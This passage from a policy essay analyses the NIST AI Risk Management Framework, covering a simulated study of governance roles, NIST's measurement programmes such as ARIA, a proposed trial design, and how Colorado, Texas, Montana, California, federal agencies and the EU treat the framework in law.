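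Simons and Broniatowski call the three problems hard cases. In one, the lender had made a borderline decision against an applicant and justified it weakly. In another, lending patterns suggested a disparity affecting a protected group, but nobody knew the cause or who was accountable. The last was workflow drift, in which staff had come to rely too much on the system. Four roles, two systems and three cases made 24 combinations, and five responses to each gave 120 responses in total.

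A language model then scored every response against a fixed rubric. A response had "governance value" if the proposed work would improve the organisation's ability to see a problem, assign responsibility, make a decision or correct a fault. It counted as plausible risk reduction if it also had a concrete mechanism that would make harm less likely or less severe. Partial success counted as failure in the main results.

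All 120 responses earned full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable tasks. They differed by role when those tasks had to lead to a decision. Of the 30 responses from each role, governance value appeared in all 30 from the senior executive, 18 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to differences in authority, not to better reasoning in senior roles. A system owner may be the first to notice a fault but often cannot pause the system or pay for a repair.

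The two AI systems differed in another way.

| Result | Scoring model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Framework fully fits the system as people use it | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

A scoring model has thresholds, error rates and approval ratios that a manager can adjust or monitor. Much of the assistant's risk, by contrast, comes from how underwriters read its drafts and how far they trust them. In 19 responses about the assistant, the simulated employee produced governance value even though the framework did not fully fit the system, but none reached plausible risk reduction. Over-reliance on the assistant was the hardest case, with no risk reduction in 20 responses. At our lender, an analyst might record that loan officers sign drafts after ten seconds, but the officers will keep doing so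 until someone lowers their targets or changes the procedure.

A language model wrote the responses and a language model scored them, so the study tests the logic of NIST's text and does not observe real firms. Simons and Broniatowski say they are not predicting how employees would behave. The p-values for the differences between roles are under 0.000001, so the pattern in the model's output is unlikely to be chance, but they are not evidence about actual lenders.

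The design has two further limits. A proposal earns a strong mark only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and executives already have that power, so the scoring rule itself creates part of the difference between roles. All the responses were also produced with the AI RMF available, so the study cannot show whether the framework helped.

Their advice to NIST is sensible even without the numbers. They want the Playbook to connect each activity to the decision it should improve, the person who interprets the result and the authority needed to act. The lender would then name, alongside its monthly check of 100 notes, the executive who can suspend the note-writer.

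### Measurement without measures

Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations select their own metrics, starting with those for the most significant risks. The Berkeley profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), warns developers against ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure, and directs them to tests by outside groups. This advice is more useful to developers of large models than to lenders.

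Even organisations that measure may produce figures that nobody can compare. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, traces part of the problem to test scenarios that evaluators choose without explaining their choice. The lender's error rate also depended on whether it counted statements or notes, and a rival could use whichever count made its own published rate look better.

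NIST's most developed answer is a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST used harmless tasks as stand-ins for serious risks. An application that had to avoid revealing television plots stood in for one that guards private or dangerous information. A meal planner that had to respect dietary needs represented the risks of personalisation, including harmful bias, and a travel guide represented confabulation.

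NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts (model testing), deliberate attacks (red teaming) and ordinary use by volunteers or other testers (field testing). Annotators judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. The pilot report from NIST (2025) combines the results into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

| Test | Travel guide | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
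|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In these examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three test scores. The red teaming and field testing scores each average the annotators' judgements and the testers' perceptions. NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each covers a different application and task, but the differences within a column are informative. The meal planner scored more than twice as badly on scripted prompts as in field testing, so it would have looked much safer to a company that ran only the field test.

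The pilot shows why one kind of test is not enough. But its scores cover only validity and reliability, one of the seven trustworthiness characteristics, and NIST sets no score at which a company should stop. Annotators were also sometimes unsure whether an application had broken its rules. Before NIST's calibration, they could not tell in 111 of their 741 answers. NIST is still working on how to carry this uncertainty through to the final score. The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, September 2026) sets out the components of an ARIA-style test.

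NIST has also begun to test models itself, launching its AI Technology Evaluation platform in July with three tests and results from a single model (NIST, 2026). Outside groups supply data that developers cannot see in advance, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. It plans to reach hundreds of tests. The first three cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so they do not yet help a lender check an underwriting note. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* cautions readers not to expect similar results on new tasks.

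Hiding test data should make it harder for developers to train for the test, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In a computer simulation of the AI market, Dave and colleagues found that private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) offers a method for organisations that must design their own tests. Organisations begin with their objectives, then build the tests, run them and interpret the results. Marks welcomes the lack of a standard test, citing the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. That danger is real, but applicants and supervisors still cannot compare lenders if every lender designs its own test.

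Shared scenarios could solve part of this problem. Choong and colleagues took six uses of AI that financial experts had suggested, including drafting credit memos, and used a language model and human reviewers to expand them into 107 detailed scenarios. Two lenders could run the same credit-memo scenario and count errors in the same way, but still set their own error limits.

### A study that could show an effect on harm

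Comparable tests would also help establish whether the framework reduces harm. Researchers could compare lenders before and after they adopt it, alongside similar lenders that do not. Outside reviewers would check a random sample of underwriting notes from both groups against applicants' files.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the share of notes with a false statement falls from 4% to 3% among adopters. Among the other lenders it falls from 4% to 3.2%, because vendors have improved the models that everyone buys. The estimated effect of the framework is then a reduction of 0.2 percentage points rather than 1. With 1,000 notes per group in each period, the standard error of that estimate would be about 1.2 points even if the notes were independent, so the reviewers would need far more notes to distinguish the effect from chance.

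Companies' own incident logs would be cheaper but could be misleading. If a lender produces 100 false notes a month and staff log 20, then adopts the framework and produces 80 but logs 60, its recorded incidents triple even though the actual number falls by a fifth. A reviewer who saw only the log would conclude that the framework had done harm.

Careful lenders may also adopt first, which would make the framework look better than it is. To avoid this bias, the Cyber Risk Institute could recruit lenders willing to adopt the financial version and draw lots to decide which start immediately and which a year later. Researchers could use that version's control objectives to record what each lender had put in place. The trial could detect a difference in frequent errors, such as false debts, but not in catastrophes, which are too rare. NIST has said it will review the AI RMF's usefulness, with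 formal input from the AI community no later than 2028, so a trial that began in 2027 could still inform that review.

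## Whether laws should rely on the framework

State legislatures have relied on the framework without proof that it reduces harm. Colorado wrote it into a law on AI discrimination in 2024, and in 2025 Texas and Montana passed laws that cite NIST's documents. Colorado has since replaced its law with one that leaves the framework out.

### The arguments over legal recognition

Supporters of recognition argue that ordinary legal duties are vague. A law that requires a lender to use "reasonable care" does not specify how many tests to run or who should approve the results. If the law also names the AI RMF, the lender knows what work to do and can budget for it before anything goes wrong. In *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon told business readers that the 2024 Act's "strong safe harbors" were good news.

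A safe harbour usually takes one of two forms. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the company took reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. Under an affirmative defence, a company that broke the rule escapes liability if it proves certain facts, such as that it followed a recognised framework.

Critics on the consumer side object that a company can then use its paperwork as a defence. The rival lender, for example, set the minimum ratio between the groups' approval rates at 0.65 and launched a model that approved one group at 70% of the other's rate. If its complete file were a full defence, rejected applicants would lose their case against a company that had measured, recorded and accepted the disparity. This is a serious problem for any law that treats the framework as sufficient, because NIST lets the company set the limits. The problem is smaller if applicants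 can still sue under older discrimination law.

Opponents of state AI regulation think that even a safe harbour is too costly. It is legally optional, but a company's lawyers will seldom advise going without it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each control objective in the financial-sector version of the framework took 20 hours a year. A firm at the highest stage of AI adoption, with 230 objectives, would spend 4,600 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. A firm at the lowest stage, with 21, would spend 420. The difference suggests that a law could meet part of the objection by requiring less of companies that use little AI.

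### Colorado's 2024 Act and its repeal

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer is a company, such as a lender, that uses a system to make decisions about people. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, deployers could demonstrate reasonable care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF.

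The Act also had an affirmative defence, which Plural Policy's *SB24 205* summarises. To qualify, a company had to comply with a recognised risk framework and take specified measures to discover and correct violations. A lender that found an unlawful disparity in its monthly checks and did nothing would not have qualified, however good its documentation. The consumer objection is therefore based on too broad a reading of the Colorado defence.

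Polis signed with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the Act before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Businesses criticised its broad risk-management duties and its impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. In a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

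In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Act on constitutional grounds. The US Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the department argued that the Act's disclosure rules compelled speech, that its discrimination rules imposed unlawful race- and sex-conscious duties, and that its compliance demands were unduly burdensome. A lender has to know or estimate applicants' race or sex to compare approval rates between groups, so a state that required such tests could face the same discrimination-rule challenge even if its law didn't mention NIST.

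Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general. On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. It contains no general duty of care, no duty to run a risk management programme and no defence for following a framework.

The new Act relies on notices and individual rights instead. If the lender's scoring model materially influences a refusal, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the model's role in it. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that breaks these rules normally gets 60 days to fix the violation after the attorney general notifies it, unless it broke them knowingly or repeatedly.

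The lender's note-writer is a harder case. The Act exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, draft or present information for human review, but an underwriting note also recommends a decision. The lender might avoid the Act by removing the recommendation from the drafts, but a loan officer could still refuse a loan because a draft invented a missed payment.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the lost protections, including impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC evidently thought these process duties were worth having. An applicant who receives a notice learns about only one decision, so she cannot tell from it whether the model approves her group at, say, 70% of another group's rate. The new Act does not require anyone to check for such a disparity.

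The law firm Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing anyway. Colorado's discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with AI. Under the new Act, courts divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. A lender facing a discrimination claim would want records of its tests. Goodwin's view is a forecast, but the incentive is real. If companies do keep testing, the AI RMF would still have a role as evidence in Colorado, even though the statute no longer mentions the framework.

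Many web pages still describe the old arrangement as current. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that deployers under the new Act must run risk management programmes and that following the AI RMF can serve as an affirmative defence. Neither provision appears in the signed text. The confusion may come partly from the dates, since the 2024 text is not repealed until 1 January 2027, when the rest of the new Act also takes effect. The attorney general has said he will not enforce the 2024 text in the meantime, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

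Enforcement of the new Act may also start late. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that the pause covers any replacement law. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies cannot be penalised for anything they do up to the 14th day after the court rules on that request. If the court ruled on 1 March, the state could penalise only conduct after 15 March. EPIC notes that the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

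### The defence in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of uses, including deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent, so the approval ratio of 0.70 would not by itself mean the lender broke the law. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, and must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be cured.

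A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback from others, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review involves NIST, because the defendant must also substantially comply with the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised risk framework for AI.

In the Texas statute, following the Profile is therefore a condition attached to internal review and not a defence in itself, although *Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, presents it as one. A lender that had never read the Profile but found its own violation by red-teaming would have the same protection. Texas law also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework.

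The Texas defence is more generous than Colorado's was in one respect, because it requires the company to discover the violation but does not mention correcting it. A court might infer a duty to correct, since the notice-and-cure process implies one, but read literally, the clause could let a company find a violation, leave it uncorrected and still claim the defence. This makes the consumer objection stronger in Texas than it was in Colorado.

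The Texas law's choice of the Profile is also odd, because the law covers AI of every kind and the Profile concerns only systems that generate content. A lender with a loan-scoring model would find little in the Profile about approval thresholds, and would do better to rely on the AI RMF itself as "another" recognised framework.

### When a law cites a document that changes

NIST is revising the AI RMF and may later revise the Profile. Texas law cites the most recent version, so part of that law depends on what NIST publishes next.

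If NIST rewrote the Profile, the condition for the Texas defence would change on the day of publication, without a vote in Texas. A company that had followed the July 2024 text might no longer qualify, because the statute has no transition period. The statute also does not specify whether the version that applies is the one current when the violation occurred, when the company found it or when the case reached court. A rewrite could instead make the defence easier. If NIST dropped information integrity from its list of risks on White House instructions, companies could stop that work and keep their protection, and a federal instruction would have changed liability under state law.

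Renaming the Profile would probably cause less trouble. The statute quotes its full title, including the words "Artificial Intelligence", which federal agencies have begun to replace with "super intelligence". If NIST stated that a renamed document replaced the Profile, a Texas court would have good reason to treat the new document as the latest version, though a company could still have to pay lawyers to argue the point.

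Withdrawal would be more awkward. The last published text might still count as the most recent version, or a withdrawn document might have no current version, in which case nobody could comply with it. The clause on other recognised frameworks reduces the problem, since a company could follow the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 instead. But the statute does not define "recognised", and a company would learn whether its choice qualified only after the attorney general had sued.

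Legislators could avoid all this by citing a dated edition, but that would freeze the guidance. The 2024 Profile has only one suggested action that mentions autonomous agents, and a law tied to that edition would still have only that one in 2030. It would be better for a state official to approve each new edition and set the date when it takes effect. Colorado's 2024 Act partly did this by letting the attorney general designate frameworks.

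### Montana and California

Montana's Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act of 2025, names the AI RMF but offers no defence for following it. When an AI system controls critical infrastructure in whole or in part, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers guidance in the framework's latest version.

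Montana's law requires only that the operator's policy "considers" the framework, and the operator writes that policy after deploying the system, too late for the decision that MANAGE 1.1 covers. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the original bill was stricter and required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement. The framework has a similar outcome in MANAGE 2.4, on switching off systems that don't perform as intended, but a Montana operator could consider it and decide against it. Still, because operators only have to consider the framework, a revision by NIST would affect Montana's law much less than Texas's.

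California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Each must publish its own safety framework and describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. That wording, which the Governor of California (2025) repeats in announcing the law, does not name NIST. A developer could cite the AI RMF in its description but would not gain immunity by doing so.

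California also considered a defence and decided against it. The 2025 version of Senate Bill 813 gave developers an affirmative defence against certain civil claims if an approved private body had certified their systems, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The version that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for state-designated auditors. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the scheme's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

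That rule would suit the AI RMF better than a full defence does. A lender that had followed the framework could show the court its tests, its limits and the name of the executive who approved the launch. The court could then ask why the lender had chosen 0.65. Careful companies would still benefit from their records, but applicants would not lose simply because the records existed. Businesses would lose some of the certainty that was the main attraction of a safe harbour.

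### Federal agencies and banks

Federal rules currently give the framework less legal weight than Texas law does. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before deployment, assess their likely effects, monitor them in use and provide human oversight. These duties resemble parts of the framework's Map, Measure and Manage functions, but an agency could not meet them merely by citing the AI RMF. Representative Lieu's bill would give the framework more legal weight at the federal level.

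Bank examiners at the OCC likewise use their own list of sixteen components, such as permitted use, testing and vendor risk, rather than NIST's four functions. A bank could organise its AI risk work around the AI RMF, but its supervisor would judge the controls rather than the choice of framework.

Commercial pressure may matter more than either set of rules. Dhiman (2026) writes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. A supplier that wants the contract may have little choice but to follow the framework, although no statute requires it to.

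### Correspondence with standards and laws abroad

NIST has produced crosswalks with Singapore and Japan that match the AI RMF to Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, both of which are voluntary. A lender that had recorded human oversight under MAP 3.5 could find the matching item in the Singaporean list and reuse the record. The crosswalks do not commit either government to treating the AI RMF as a defence or as proof of compliance. Texas, by contrast, has given the Profile legal effect, because complying with it can change the outcome of a case.

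Crosswalk tables also link the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Dhiman warns that these tables can mislead readers into thinking the three are nearly interchangeable.

| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes them | Organisations that want the certificate | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems in the EU |
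| What an assessor certifies | Nothing | The organisation's management system | Each high-risk system undergoes a conformity assessment |
| Consequence of a breach | None from NIST | Loss of the certificate | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. Accredited bodies issue certificates that typically last three years, with an audit every year. Certification gives outsiders an independent check on how a company works, which the AI RMF lacks. But the auditor examines the organisation's processes, and the standard leaves what counts as unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Both of our lenders might be certified even though their approval limits differ.

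The EU Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk, and assessing people's creditworthiness is one of them. Under the framework, the lender might conclude from its own scores that the loan model's overall risk is modest, but that would not change the model's legal category in the EU. The lender would still have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy, complete the conformity assessment, and monitor the system afterwards. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these duties for listed uses such as credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

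Much of the lender's file would help it comply with the Act. Its fairness tests under MEASURE 2.11 are relevant to data quality, and its plans under MAP 3.5 are relevant to human oversight. But the lender could not present the file as proof of compliance. The Act grants a presumption of conformity to systems that meet harmonised European standards, which European standards bodies write for this purpose and the EU lists in its Official Journal. The AI RMF is not one of these standards. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not replace the conformity assessment either, because it covers how the lender manages AI and not the loan model itself.
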